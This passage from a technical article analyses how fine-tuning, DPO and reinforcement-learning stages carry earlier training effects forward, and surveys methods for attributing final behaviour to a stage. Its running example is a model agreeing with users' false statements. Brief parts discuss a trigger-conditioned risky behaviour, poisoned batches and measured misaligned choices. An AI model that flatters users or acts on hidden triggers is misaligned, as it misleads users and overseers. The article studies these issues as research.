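At $\beta=0.2$, a shift of $-1.5$ requires $s=0.426$, so raters would need to prefer the correction in only 57% of the pairs to produce the observed drop. If they preferred it in every pair, the loss would have no minimum, and $\theta$ would keep falling as long as training continued.

Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum from DPO. If a share $s$ of the example responses agree with the user, the loss is lowest at $p=s$, whatever $p$ was before. At its optimum, fine-tuning sets behaviour to a fixed value, while DPO shifts it from where it was. With balanced data ($s=0.5$), the fine-tuning optimum is $p=0.5$ and the DPO shift is zero, which explains why balanced fine-tuning evened out the checkpoints of Liu and colleagues and balanced DPO didn't. The match is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of behaviour and a balanced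 dataset, so it doesn't show that DPO shifts all models equally when the data are one-sided.

### What the formula assumes

The closed form describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. A stage that stops early leaves the model somewhere between its starting point and the optimum, and its exact position depends on the path the updates take.

The formula also assumes that the model's answers to each prompt can be adjusted independently, as if it had unlimited capacity. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training it to correct one false statement more often may change its answers to other prompts. Under the rewritten objective, the best policy for a limited model is the one it can reach with the smallest average KL divergence from $\pi^*$. The shift may therefore differ between starting points, because different starting weights may make different policies reachable.

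Many current recipes omit the KL term, as the Olmo 3 team did in its reinforcement learning in 2025. Without this term, the optimum puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward. In the running example, the model would stop agreeing altogether, whether it started at $\theta=1$ or at $\theta=0$. A run without the KL term that ends at $\theta=-0.5$ has therefore not reached its optimum, and we can't use the formula to predict where the same run would have ended from another start.

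If the penalty term is present, the description of the alternative to a stage has to include the term's reference policy. The calculation above assumes that the reference is whichever model the stage starts from. Suppose the reference is instead a fixed checkpoint, such as the model after stage A, and the developer reuses that checkpoint after skipping stage A. The optimum is then the same as in the actual run, and $p(0,1)$ is 0.378, because the model inherits stage A's influence through the penalty.

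Finally, the constant shift depends on there being just two answers. Real models can agree or correct in countless ways, and these may earn different rewards. The general formula for the shift is

$$\theta_B-\theta_A=\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{correct}]}$$

and its averages depend on how the starting model words its answers. Suppose that polite corrections earn 0.4 and that agreement and blunt corrections both earn 0. If 55% of the model's corrections are polite after stage A, the shift is about $-1.5$, as observed. If only 20% of the pretrained model's corrections are polite, its shift is $-0.82$ and $p(0,1)$ is 0.305 instead of 0.182. Stage A would then have made stage B more effective by teaching the model to be polite, and a developer who measured only how often it agrees would not have noticed.

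### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Two models can have the same policy and still differ internally, so the formula does not determine whether a stage adds to a model's existing mechanism or builds a new one. Researchers have investigated this by comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

Early work mostly found that the old mechanism survived. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on mathematics were much better at keeping track of the things a text mentions and their properties. The circuit, the set of internal components that does this tracking, was mainly the same before and after fine-tuning. In both cases it followed the position of the right item in the text, and the fine-tuned models improved mostly because they handled that positional information better. The original model's circuit, run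 with the fine-tuned weights, even did better than the whole original model. If this is typical, the effect of a stage depends heavily on what earlier stages have already built. The finding also fits the claim by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly adds a "wrapper". They warn that practitioners could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on a task that seems unrelated.

Some fine-tuning adds little more than a constant. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied cases in which a model draws conclusions that its fine-tuning data never state. For example, after training on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities, a model may work out which city that is. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ beside it.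 For an internal signal $h$, the output changes from $Wh$ to

$$Wh+BAh$$

The added term $BAh$ can be different for every input. Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on a single layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, then compared the added terms at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the terms lay along one line, even though $B$ and $A$ had rank 64 and could have produced vectors in 64 independent directions.

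Wang and colleagues next replaced $BAh$ with a fixed vector $v$, known as a steering vector. When they trained such a vector directly, it did as well as LoRA or better on the tasks without a hidden trigger. This is a clear example of a soft intervention, because the new mechanism is the old one plus a constant. The evidence has limits, though. Vectors extracted from the LoRA-trained models generalised less well than LoRA. Wang and colleagues also chose the best layer for each task and did not modify the attention parts of the network. Full fine-tuning changes many more weights and might work differently.

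Adding a constant vector inside the network can shift behaviour by different amounts on different prompts. At the end of the network the shift is roughly constant, because the log-odds between two next tokens are a linear function of the final signal, apart from a normalisation step. If the vector is added earlier, later layers can amplify or cancel it, depending on the prompt. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model had to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and play safe otherwise. Although they added the same vector to every prompt, the model learned to tell the two cases apart almost perfectly on prompts like those in training. It did badly when they tested whether it could report having such a trigger, and so did the LoRA version.

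Reinforcement learning may also need only small additions. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning improved mathematics scores nearly as much as full fine-tuning, and that LoRA closed most of the remaining gap. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a rank-1 LoRA recovered 73–90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning, with about 0.03% as many trainable parameters. That work covers one model, and its attempts to steer the model with the directions it found were inconclusive. Both results show that a small change is enough for much of the gain, but they don't show that full fine-tuning makes the same small change.

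The findings differ for skills a model doesn't have yet. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, examine a method that locates the neurons that matter for a task and then trains only those. They argue that this method picks the wrong neurons for a new task, because the neurons that look important before fine-tuning differ drastically from the ones that govern the finished model. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because Prakash and colleagues studied an ability that the original model already had. A pretrained model can presumably both agree with a user and correct one, so stage B is probably more like the familiar tasks than the new ones. Even so, the same recipe could affect an inherited mechanism more or less strongly after a different stage A.

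Chen and colleagues propose a way to estimate the later mechanism in advance. Let $E_w(a)$ be the importance of neuron $a$ in a model with weights $w$, measured by how much the output changes when one replaces the neuron's activation with its value on a different input. Let $S(w)$ be the gradient of that importance with respect to the weights. They fine-tune briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, which changes the weights by a small $\Delta w$, and then extrapolate to a change $K$ times as large:

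$$E_{\text{after}}(a)\approx E_w(a)+\tfrac12\big[S(w)+S(w+K\Delta w)\big]\cdot K\Delta w$$

Suppose one neuron has an importance of 0.10, which the trial run raises by 0.01, and another has an importance of 0.30, which the trial run lowers by 0.002. With $K=40$ and a constant gradient, the estimates are 0.50 and 0.22, so the first neuron now ranks higher. Since nobody knows the right $K$, Chen and colleagues average over ten values. They report that training the neurons chosen this way works better than training those located by existing methods.

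This method is attractive for a causal model of training because it predicts a new mechanism from the old weights and the data without running the whole stage. One could apply it to the pretraining checkpoint to estimate what stage B would have done there. But it extrapolates in a straight line from a very short trial run, so its prediction would be wrong if the full run changed direction.

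## Writing the stage as a step in a dynamical system

A formula for the optimum of a stage doesn't show how far a real run gets before it stops, so we have to follow the updates one at a time. This treats training as a dynamical system, in which a rule repeatedly turns the current state into the next one. In such a system, part of what an earlier stage did can survive a later one, whereas we assumed that none of it does under the hard intervention on the result and that all of it does under the constant shift.

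### The training state and the update map

The training state consists of the weights and the optimiser's memory. For gradient descent with momentum, it is the pair $z_k=(w_k,v_k)$. The full update rule in Zhang and colleagues also has weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. With $\lambda$ for the strength of that pull, one update is

$$v_{k+1}=\mu v_k+G_k(w_k)+\lambda w_k,\qquad w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta_k v_{k+1}$$

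The update map $\Psi_k$ is the function that takes $z_k$ to $z_{k+1}$. It has an index because the batch of data and the learning rate change from one update to the next. A stage is many of these maps composed. If stage B runs from update $m$ to the end of training at $K$, then

$$F_B=\Psi_{K-1}\circ\cdots\circ\Psi_{m+1}\circ\Psi_m$$

The final state is $F_B(F_A(z_0))$ with stage A and $F_B(z_0)$ without it. If the developer starts every stage with fresh momentum, another map between $F_A$ and $F_B$ keeps the weights and sets the momentum to zero.

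Skipping an update leaves the whole state unchanged. An update with a gradient of zero still changes it, because the old momentum keeps moving the weights and weight decay keeps shrinking them. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay coefficient of $\lambda=0.1$ and no momentum, 10,000 such updates would shrink every weight to 37% of its initial value. So training on text the model already predicts perfectly is not the same as skipping the stage.

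Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that also keeps a running average of squared gradients. That makes the state larger and the update map more complicated, but the reasoning is the same.

### The dynamical answer for the running example

Suppose that stage B pulls the log-odds of agreement towards $-1$, and that each update closes 1% of the remaining distance:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-0.01\,(\theta_k+1)$$

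After 138 updates, $0.99^{138}=0.25$ of the original distance is left. If the developer stops there, the stage as a whole is

$$\theta_B=-1+0.25\,(\theta_A+1)$$

| | $\theta$ before stage B | $\theta$ after stage B | Final $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage A run | 1 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| Stage A skipped | 0 | −0.75 | 0.321 |

The first row again matches the observed run. The missing $p(0,1)$ is now 0.321, so stage A raises the finished model's agreement by 0.057. Stage A's effect in log-odds was 1 immediately after the stage and is 0.25 at the end of training, so the retention factor $\rho$, the share of the effect that remains, is 0.25.

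A fixed target of $-1$ suits a stage whose optimum does not depend on where it starts. One example is preference training that uses the same reference checkpoint in both runs and stops well before it converges. If the reference is instead the model the stage starts from, the target moves with the starting point and this equation is wrong.

The observed run cannot tell us $\rho$, because the equation

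$$\theta_B=-0.5+\rho\,(\theta_A-1)$$

gives $\theta_B=-0.5$ at $\theta_A=1$ for every value of $\rho$. Setting $\rho=0$ gives the hard intervention on the result, with $p(0,1)=0.378$, and $\rho=1$ gives the constant shift, with $p(0,1)=0.182$. A developer who had saved a few checkpoints during stage B would have more to go on. In this example, $\theta$ falls by 0.02 in the first update and by only about 0.005 in the last, so the curve flattens in a way that hints at a target near $-1$. But a learning rate that falls towards zero would flatten the curve as well, so the developer would have to allow for the schedule.

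### How a small difference is carried forward

In the example, every update multiplies the difference between two runs by 0.99. A real model has billions of weights, and the multiplier becomes a matrix. To find it, one differentiates the update map with respect to the state:

$$M_k=\begin{pmatrix} I-\eta_k(H_k+\lambda I) & -\eta_k\mu I\\ H_k+\lambda I & \mu I\end{pmatrix}$$

$H_k$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If two runs differ by a small amount $\delta_k$ before an update on the same batch, they differ by about $M_k\delta_k$ after it. The propagator from one point in training to a later one is the product of the matrices in between:

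$$P=M_{K-1}M_{K-2}\cdots M_m$$

With momentum, the difference between two runs may not shrink steadily, even for a single weight. For example, suppose $\eta=0.1$, $\mu=0.9$, the curvature is 1, there is no weight decay, and the two runs start with the same momentum but weights that differ by 1. Without momentum, the difference would shrink to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 over the first three updates. With momentum, it goes to 0.9, 0.72, 0.49 and 0.23, then becomes slightly negative after the fifth update, so the run that started with the larger weight now has the smaller one. The effect of an earlier stage can therefore briefly change sign during a later one, and its value at one checkpoint may be a misleading guide to its value at the next.

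### Estimating the effect of a stage from one run

Zhang and colleagues use the propagator to estimate, without retraining, what skipping a stage would have done. For a stage consisting of a single update $t$, the derivation has three steps.

1. Skipping the update would have left the state at $z_t$ instead of $z_{t+1}$. The difference right after the update is therefore known exactly:

$$d_t=\begin{pmatrix}-\eta_t v_{t+1}\\ v_{t+1}-v_t\end{pmatrix}$$

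2. Imagine a run that takes only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the update and then trains as usual, and let $z_K(\epsilon)$ be its final state. The actual run has $\epsilon=1$ and the run that skips the update has $\epsilon=0$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the actual run, followed by the chain rule, gives

$$z_K(1)-z_K(0)\approx\frac{dz_K}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=1}=M_{K-1}\cdots M_{t+1}\,d_t$$

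3. The top half of this vector is the estimated difference in the final weights, $E_t$. Multiplying it by the gradient of the behaviour $\gamma$ with respect to the weights gives the estimated effect on behaviour:

$$\hat\tau_{K,t}=\nabla_w\gamma(x,w_K)^\top E_t$$

Every quantity here comes from the actual run. $E_t$ doesn't depend on the test input $x$, so one can compute it once and reuse it for any question about the finished model.

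In the running example, treat stage A as one update that raised $\theta$ by 1. Stage B's propagator is 0.25. The behaviour is $p$, whose slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)=0.378\times0.622=0.235$ in the finished model. The estimate is

$$0.235\times0.25\times1=0.059$$

and the exact effect is 0.057. The estimate is slightly too high because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is flatter at $\theta=-0.75$ than at $\theta=-0.5$, and the estimate uses the slope at $-0.5$ throughout.

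Zhang and colleagues define the estimate for a stage with many updates as the sum of the estimates for its single updates. This sum can differ from the effect of skipping all the updates together. For example, stage A might take two updates that each close half the distance to $\theta=\tfrac43$, so that $\theta$ goes from 0 to $\tfrac23$ and then to 1. The first update's contribution of $\tfrac23$ shrinks to $\tfrac13$ during the second update, which adds another $\tfrac13$. The sum is $\tfrac23$, although skipping both updates would have lowered $\theta$ by 1. The estimated effect on the finished model would then be 0.039 instead of 0.059.

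The sum is wrong here because each single-update estimate assumes that the rest of the stage still happens. In their proof of the error bound, Zhang and colleagues carry forward the whole difference between the states before and after the stage, which gives 0.059 however many updates stage A had. This method seems better for long stages, and it needs only the checkpoints immediately before and after the skipped stage and the propagator of the training that followed.

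### How large the error can get

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of their estimate. The bound grows with the square of the total size of the skipped updates, and it is larger when the curvature of the loss changes quickly as the parameters change. It also grows exponentially with the learning rate, the instability of training and the number of updates from the start of the skipped stage to the end of training. They conclude that the estimate should be most reliable for late stages and stable training, and that the effects of early stages in chaotic training are fundamentally hard to attribute.

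The running example shows the first of these dependences. If stage A had moved $\theta$ four times as far, from $-3$ to 1, the estimate would be 0.235 and the exact effect 0.195. The error would be about twenty times as large, rising from 0.002 to 0.040.

This is an upper limit, so the actual error may be far smaller. But the limit is loosest for the question people probably ask most, which is how a large early stage affected a model that had a lot of training afterwards.

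### Tests against retraining

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained models in three stages on different data, estimated the effect of each stage on many test inputs, and retrained with the stage skipped. The correlations between the estimated and the actual effects were:

| Task | Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits at three rotations (MNIST) | Small network, roughly 100,000 weights | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
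| Hair colour in photographs (CelebA) | ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Gemma 3 with a classifier on top | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from three countries | DenseNet-121 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

On the digits, they also tested a single inserted example and a few batches with wrong labels, and the correlation averaged 0.946 over all five tests. An earlier method that traces the influence of single training examples did about as well on the digits, averaging 0.942, but much worse on CelebA, where its correlation for the third stage was 0.42.

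The CelebA results fit the prediction that late stages are easier to attribute, but the X-ray results don't, since their last stage has the lowest correlation. With only three stages per task, neither pattern is strong evidence.

A high correlation also does not show that the estimates have the right size. If every estimate were two thirds of the true effect, as in the two-update example above, the correlation would still be 1. These tests therefore support claims about which test inputs a stage affected most better than they support a claim that a stage raised some probability by 0.06.

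In a more practical test, the researchers divided one training run into ten stages and looked for those that taught the model an unwanted shortcut. On CelebA, the shortcut was to use a person's gender as a clue to their hair colour. When they retrained without the two stages with the largest estimated contribution to predicting gender, the log-likelihood of the gender label fell by 0.113. Skipping the stage with the most negative estimate raised it by 0.086. Both changes went in the predicted direction, which matters most for finding the source of a problem.

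The method could pick out poisoned batches among clean ones, but it worked less well when the researchers hid harmful examples in every batch, because there were no clean batches for comparison. A stage-level estimate can't be used to identify which examples within a stage were responsible.

The models in these tests were small compared with current language models, and the stages were short. Each X-ray stage, for example, had 1,000 images and about 40 updates. In separate tests, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters using LoRA, which trained fewer than a million weights in each. The correlations were between 0.87 and 0.99, but the stage they estimated had only 20 updates. For the largest model and dataset, ordinary fine-tuning took 979 seconds. Training with the necessary records took 1,049 seconds, and computing the estimates took another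 1,497.

The main obstacle to using the method on a larger model is the size of the propagator. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix would have about $2\times10^{20}$ entries. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately, which ignores how a change in one layer affects the others. They also need a record of the gradients and optimiser states during training, which developers rarely keep. They say it is "an open research question" whether the method can work for large models.

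### Splitting training into segments

Another approach uses fewer resources and needs only a handful of checkpoints. It grew out of influence functions, which estimate how the optimal weights would shift if one training example counted slightly less. Influence functions use only the finished model and assume that training has reached a unique optimum. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that they cannot separate the effects of pretraining data from those of fine-tuning data.

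*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why influence functions are difficult to apply to a model trained on two datasets in turn. Applying them requires pooling the data, which assumes that the final weights are optimal for both datasets. But the model may have partly forgotten the first dataset while training on the second.

Their own method divides training into segments, which can be the actual stages. Within a segment, it treats the average curvature $\bar H$ and the average gradients as constant. For plain gradient descent with an average learning rate of $\bar\eta$ over $n$ updates, the propagator of the whole segment simplifies to

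$$\bar P=(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^n\approx e^{-\bar\eta n\bar H}$$

This gives each direction in the space of weights its own retention factor. In a direction with curvature $c$, the share of a difference that survives the segment is

$$\rho(c)=e^{-\bar\eta n c}$$

With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 updates, for example:

| Curvature $c$ | Share of a difference that survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 |
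| 0.139 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 |

Training removes the influence of the starting weights in directions where the loss curves sharply, but preserves it in flat directions. One stage can therefore act almost like a hard intervention on some aspects of a model and leave others nearly untouched. This may help explain why the student model of Lee and colleagues imitated a teacher that lacked Korean almost perfectly but still relearned Korean quickly. The imitation loss may have been flat in some directions that matter for Korean.

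To estimate what removing one example from the first of two stages would do to the final weights, Bae and colleagues first compute how far the removal would have shifted the weights by the end of that stage. They then multiply the shift by the second stage's propagator:

$$\Delta w\approx\frac{1}{N_1}\,\bar P_2\,\bar r_1,\qquad \bar r_1=(I-\bar P_1)\,\bar H_1^{-1}\,\bar g_1$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of examples in the first stage and $\bar g_1$ is the example's average gradient. If the first stage runs for a very long time, $\bar P_1$ goes to zero in every curved direction and $\bar r_1$ becomes the influence function. If the stage stops early, $\bar r_1$ is smaller in the flatter directions, because training has not yet moved far in them.

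Bae and colleagues tested the method on models with 560 thousand to 120 million parameters. Two of the tests used two-stage training. In one, a model learned digits rotated by four different angles and then digits at a fifth angle. The researchers used the method to predict how removing first-stage images would change the model's answers on second-stage images. It ranked these effects more accurately than influence functions and the other methods in the comparison.

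The segment method of Bae and colleagues averages over the random choice of batches, so its estimate is closer to $\bar\tau$, a recipe's average effect. Zhang and colleagues instead follow one recorded run and estimate $\tau(s)$.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later made the segment method more accurate by improving the calculation that involves $\bar H^{-1}$, which is usually a rough approximation. With this improvement, influence functions reached a rank correlation with retraining of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when averaged over several trained models. Wang and colleagues also found that directions of low curvature are essential for good estimates. The effects of earlier stages survive in these directions, so an approximation that neglects them would probably understate what those stages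 contributed.

### Effects on the spread of outcomes

All of these methods predict either one run or an average. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how the training data affect the whole distribution of models that a recipe can produce. Its measures include the changes in mean and variance, and a general distance between the distributions before and after a change to the data.

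The distinction also matters for the effect of a stage. Suppose that without a certain stage, every run ends with $p=0.378$. With the stage, half of the runs end at 0.200 and half at 0.556. The average is still 0.378, so the average effect is zero, although the stage changes the behaviour of every model. A developer who trains only one model would see either a large fall or a large rise.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found examples of this kind in small experiments. In one, removing the data point that most affected the distribution changed the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. In another, they predicted which handwritten digits would mainly change the variance if removed, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

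Attribution methods predict the effect of removing a single example poorly, which had cast doubt on the whole approach. Bae and colleagues saw the same drop in all the methods they compared. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, one example out of thousands barely changes the distribution of outcomes, so the randomness of retraining hides its effect. The poor results may therefore come from a noisy test rather than from the methods. This is encouraging for questions about whole stages, since a stage usually has a far larger effect than one example.

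### When the model produces its own training data

So far we have assumed that the later data are the same whether or not an earlier stage took place. This assumption fails in on-policy training because the model trains on its own outputs, so what a stage can change depends on what the model already does.

Take the simplest case, with two possible responses, agreeing and correcting, and no KL penalty. The expected reward is

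$$p\,r(\text{agree})+(1-p)\,r(\text{correct})$$

Reinforcement learning moves $\theta$ in the direction that increases it. Since $dp/d\theta=p(1-p)$, the expected gradient is

$$\Delta r\;p(1-p),\qquad \Delta r=r(\text{agree})-r(\text{correct})$$

This is $0.25\,\Delta r$ at $p=0.5$ and $0.0196\,\Delta r$ at $p=0.02$, about a thirteenth as much. When $p$ is small, the model rarely produces the response, so the scorer rarely rewards or punishes it.

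This is easy to see in group-based methods such as the one used for Olmo 3. If a behaviour has a probability of 0.02 and the model writes eight responses to a prompt, then in 85% of groups no response shows the behaviour, so the method cannot compare responses that show it with responses that don't. At a probability of 0.5, fewer than 1% of groups lack this comparison.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limitation. If every example response shows the behaviour, the gradient on $\theta$ is $1-p$, which at $p=0.02$ is 0.98, fifty times the gradient from reinforcement learning with $\Delta r=1$. An early round of fine-tuning can therefore make a behaviour common enough for later reinforcement learning to strengthen it, which is one reason reversing the order of two stages can change the result.

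On-policy training can also make an initial difference grow. With many small updates, the gradient above implies that the quantity

$$2\theta+e^{\theta}-e^{-\theta}$$

rises at a constant rate. Take two models that show a rewarded behaviour with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, and train them in the same way until the first reaches 0.5. The second has by then only reached 0.038. The gap between them in log-odds has grown from 0.95 to 3.24, a retention factor of about 3.4. If an earlier stage was responsible for the original gap, its effect is now more than three times as large as when that stage ended.

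An estimator that treats the later batches as fixed would miss this growth. With a reward of 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and $p=0.02$, each update should widen a small gap by a factor of $1+0.019\eta$. Keeping the sampled responses fixed and differentiating only the rest of the update gives a factor of $1-0.0004\eta$, so the gap would appear to shrink. The propagator needs an extra term for how the weights affect the data. Zhang and colleagues tested their method only on classifiers trained on fixed data, so their results provide little evidence about how well it would work for reinforcement learning.

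For the same reason, reinforcement learning can fail to change a behaviour even when the reward is well designed, if an earlier stage has made the desired response too rare for the reward to have much effect.

### When the dynamics reduce to a static causal model

Following thousands of updates is laborious, so it is often preferable to write a single equation for the model's state at the end of a stage. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, show when this is legitimate. They study systems that change continuously over time, as training approximately does when its updates are small.

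Their main condition is stability, which means that the system has exactly one equilibrium and settles there from every starting point. The system must also be stable after each intervention that the static model is supposed to cover, though its equilibrium may change.

One example from Mooij and colleagues is a row of masses joined by springs between two fixed ends, with friction. However one disturbs the masses, they come to rest in the same places. If someone holds one mass in a new position, the others settle in new places, again regardless of how they were moving before. One can therefore write an equation for each mass that gives its resting place from those of its neighbours, without reference to time. Mooij and colleagues prove that when a system settles in this way, the static model gives correct answers about interventions, because fixing a variable in the static equations gives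 the same result as fixing it in the dynamics and waiting.

A standard model of wolves and rabbits fails the test. It has two equilibria, one with no animals and one at which both populations would stay constant. But the populations generally rise and fall in endless cycles instead of settling at either. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) extends the approach to systems that keep changing, with causal models that describe how variables behave over time.

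In the running example, stage B's updates do have a single equilibrium. From any start, $\theta$ approaches $-1$, where $p=0.269$. If the developer let the stage run until it settled, the static equation would be

$$\theta_B:=-1$$

The result no longer depends on the starting point, so this is the hard intervention on the result, and stage A has no effect on the finished model.

However, the developer stopped after 138 updates, with a quarter of the distance to equilibrium remaining. Mooij and colleagues note that the static model loses the speed at which a system approaches equilibrium, and with early stopping the final parameter value depends on that speed. The stage can still be written as a structural equation, $\theta_B:=-0.75+0.25\,\theta_A$, but it needs the starting point as an input, and its coefficients hold only for that number of updates and that learning rate. Developers often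 stop before training has converged, partly to limit compute use and partly because further training can make a model worse.

The other common obstacle is that a neural network usually has many sets of weights with the same loss, and the set that training finds depends on the initial weights. Mooij and colleagues describe a similar problem with the springs. If the ends of the row are free to move, the total momentum of the masses never changes, so the system's behaviour always depends on its initial state.

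The earlier split of the log-odds into a tendency and a correction, $\theta=a+b$, behaves in the same way. Suppose that stage B minimises the loss

$$\tfrac12(a+b+1)^2$$

The gradient is the same for $a$ and $b$, so every update changes both by the same amount and their difference $a-b$ never changes. Let stage B run until it settles, and suppose that a further stage then wipes out the correction by setting $b$ to zero:

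| | Before stage B | After stage B | $p$ after stage B | $p$ after the further stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage A run | $a=1,\ b=0$ | $a=0,\ b=-1$ | 0.269 | 0.500 |
| Stage A skipped | $a=0,\ b=0$ | $a=-0.5,\ b=-0.5$ | 0.269 | 0.378 |

Stage B has erased stage A's effect on behaviour but not on the weights. The static equation $\theta_B:=-1$ is correct if the model is measured at that point, but fails once training continues.

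Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove something similar for real training algorithms. Under certain conditions, including a suitably decreasing learning rate, the sensitivity of the weights to a training example approaches the influence function plus a term in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. In their experiment on predicting concrete strength, this term hardly affected the model's predictions. But they measured predictions right after training, when the difference in the table above would also have been invisible.

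## Chaining stages and testing which account holds

The three accounts of stage B differ in only two numbers. Each computes the log-odds of agreement after the stage, $\theta'$, from the log-odds before it:

$$\theta'=c+\rho\,\theta$$

Here $\rho$ is the retention factor and $c$ is the value of $\theta$ after the stage for a model that starts at $\theta=0$. The hard intervention on the result has $\rho=0$ and $c=-0.5$, the constant shift has $\rho=1$ and $c=-1.5$, and partial retention has $\rho=0.25$ and $c=-0.75$. All three accounts fit the observed run.

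Stage A is just as ambiguous, because the developer only ran it from $\theta=0$. It might set the log-odds to 1 ($\rho=0$), add 1 to them ($\rho=1$), or halve them and then add 1 ($\rho=0.5$). In each case $c=1$. If both stages follow the same account, we get these predictions for two pipelines that the developer never ran:

| Account | $\rho$ and $c$ of stage A | $\rho$ and $c$ of stage B | $p$ if A is skipped | $p$ if B comes before A |
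|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 0 and 1 | 0 and −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.731 |
| Constant shift | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1.5 | 0.182 | 0.378 |
| Partial retention | 0.5 and 1 | 0.25 and −0.75 | 0.321 | 0.651 |

Under partial retention, for example, stage B would take the pretrained model to $-0.75$, and stage A would then take it to $1+0.5\times(-0.75)=0.625$, a probability of 0.651.

If both stages set a fixed value, only the last one matters. If both add a constant, their order makes no difference. In general, the gap in log-odds between running A first and running B first is

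$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}=c_B(1-\rho_A)-c_A(1-\rho_B)$$

which is $-1.125$ under partial retention.

The two stages may follow different accounts. At their optima, supervised fine-tuning sets behaviour to a fixed value, while preference training with a KL penalty shifts it. If stage A has $\rho=0$ and stage B has $\rho=1$, then $p$ is 0.182 when the developer skips A and 0.731 when they reverse the order. The developer would have to run both tests to distinguish this mixture from the alternatives, because two constant shifts would give the same result when A is skipped, and two fixed values would give the same result when the order is reversed.

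In a longer pipeline the retention factors multiply, like the propagators of the previous section. An early stage that raised the log-odds by 1 contributes 1/8 after three later stages with $\rho=0.5$ each, and nothing after any later stage with $\rho=0$.

### Running a stage from two starting points

To measure $\rho$, a developer can run the same stage from two checkpoints and see how much of the difference between them survives:

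$$\hat\rho=\frac{\theta'_1-\theta'_2}{\theta_1-\theta_2}$$

The pretraining checkpoint is the natural second starting point for stage B, because running stage B from it also gives the missing $p(0,1)$ directly. A developer who has lost that checkpoint could use one saved during stage A. From a checkpoint at $\theta=0.5$, the accounts predict final probabilities of 0.378 (fixed value), 0.269 (constant shift) and 0.349 (partial retention). The developer would then have to assume that the same straight line continues to $\theta=0$. A third starting point would help to check that assumption.

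The starting points should be far apart, because noise matters more when the gap is small. Suppose the final log-odds vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one run from each of two starts that are 1 apart, the standard error of $\hat\rho$ is 0.14, which makes it hard to tell partial retention from a fixed value. Five runs from each start reduce it to 0.06. If the starts are only 0.5 apart, both standard errors double.

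Some of the experiments in earlier sections already contain this test. When Liu and colleagues trained their eleven checkpoints further, balanced supervised fine-tuning had a retention factor near 0 and balanced DPO one near 1. Two other experiments give less tidy results, here in percentage points:

| Stage and measure | Starts compared | Gap before | Gap after | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
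| Olmo 3 reinforcement learning, average score | With and without DPO | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Olmo 3 reinforcement learning, GPQA | With and without DPO | 2.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| Post-training by Tice and colleagues, misaligned choices | Unfiltered and alignment | 35.5 | 21.7 | 0.61 |
| The same | Unfiltered and filtered | 13.8 | 4.1 | 0.30 |
| The same | Misalignment and unfiltered | 6.1 | −8.0 | −1.3 |

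If we trust single runs, the average score for Olmo 3 is close to a constant shift. The GPQA figure is nearly useless as an estimate of $\rho$ because the calculation divides by a gap of 2.8 points, which has a standard error of about 2.1 when each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

The last three rows share the same post-training recipe and questions, so a single retention factor should fit them, but it doesn't. For example, the misalignment model started with the highest rate of misaligned choices and ended with the second lowest. Differences between seeds and the change in prompt wording could explain some of this, but a real model could also produce such a pattern without any noise.

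### What one retention factor misses

Suppose again that $\theta=a+b$, a tendency to agree plus a correction, and that a stage leaves $a$ alone and halves $b$. The share of a difference that survives then depends on what the difference consists of:

| Difference in $a$ | Difference in $b$ | Gap in $\theta$ before | Gap in $\theta$ after | $\hat\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
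| 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | Undefined |

The stage is the same in every row. In the third row it only appears to amplify the difference, because it removes part of a correction that was hiding a difference in tendency.

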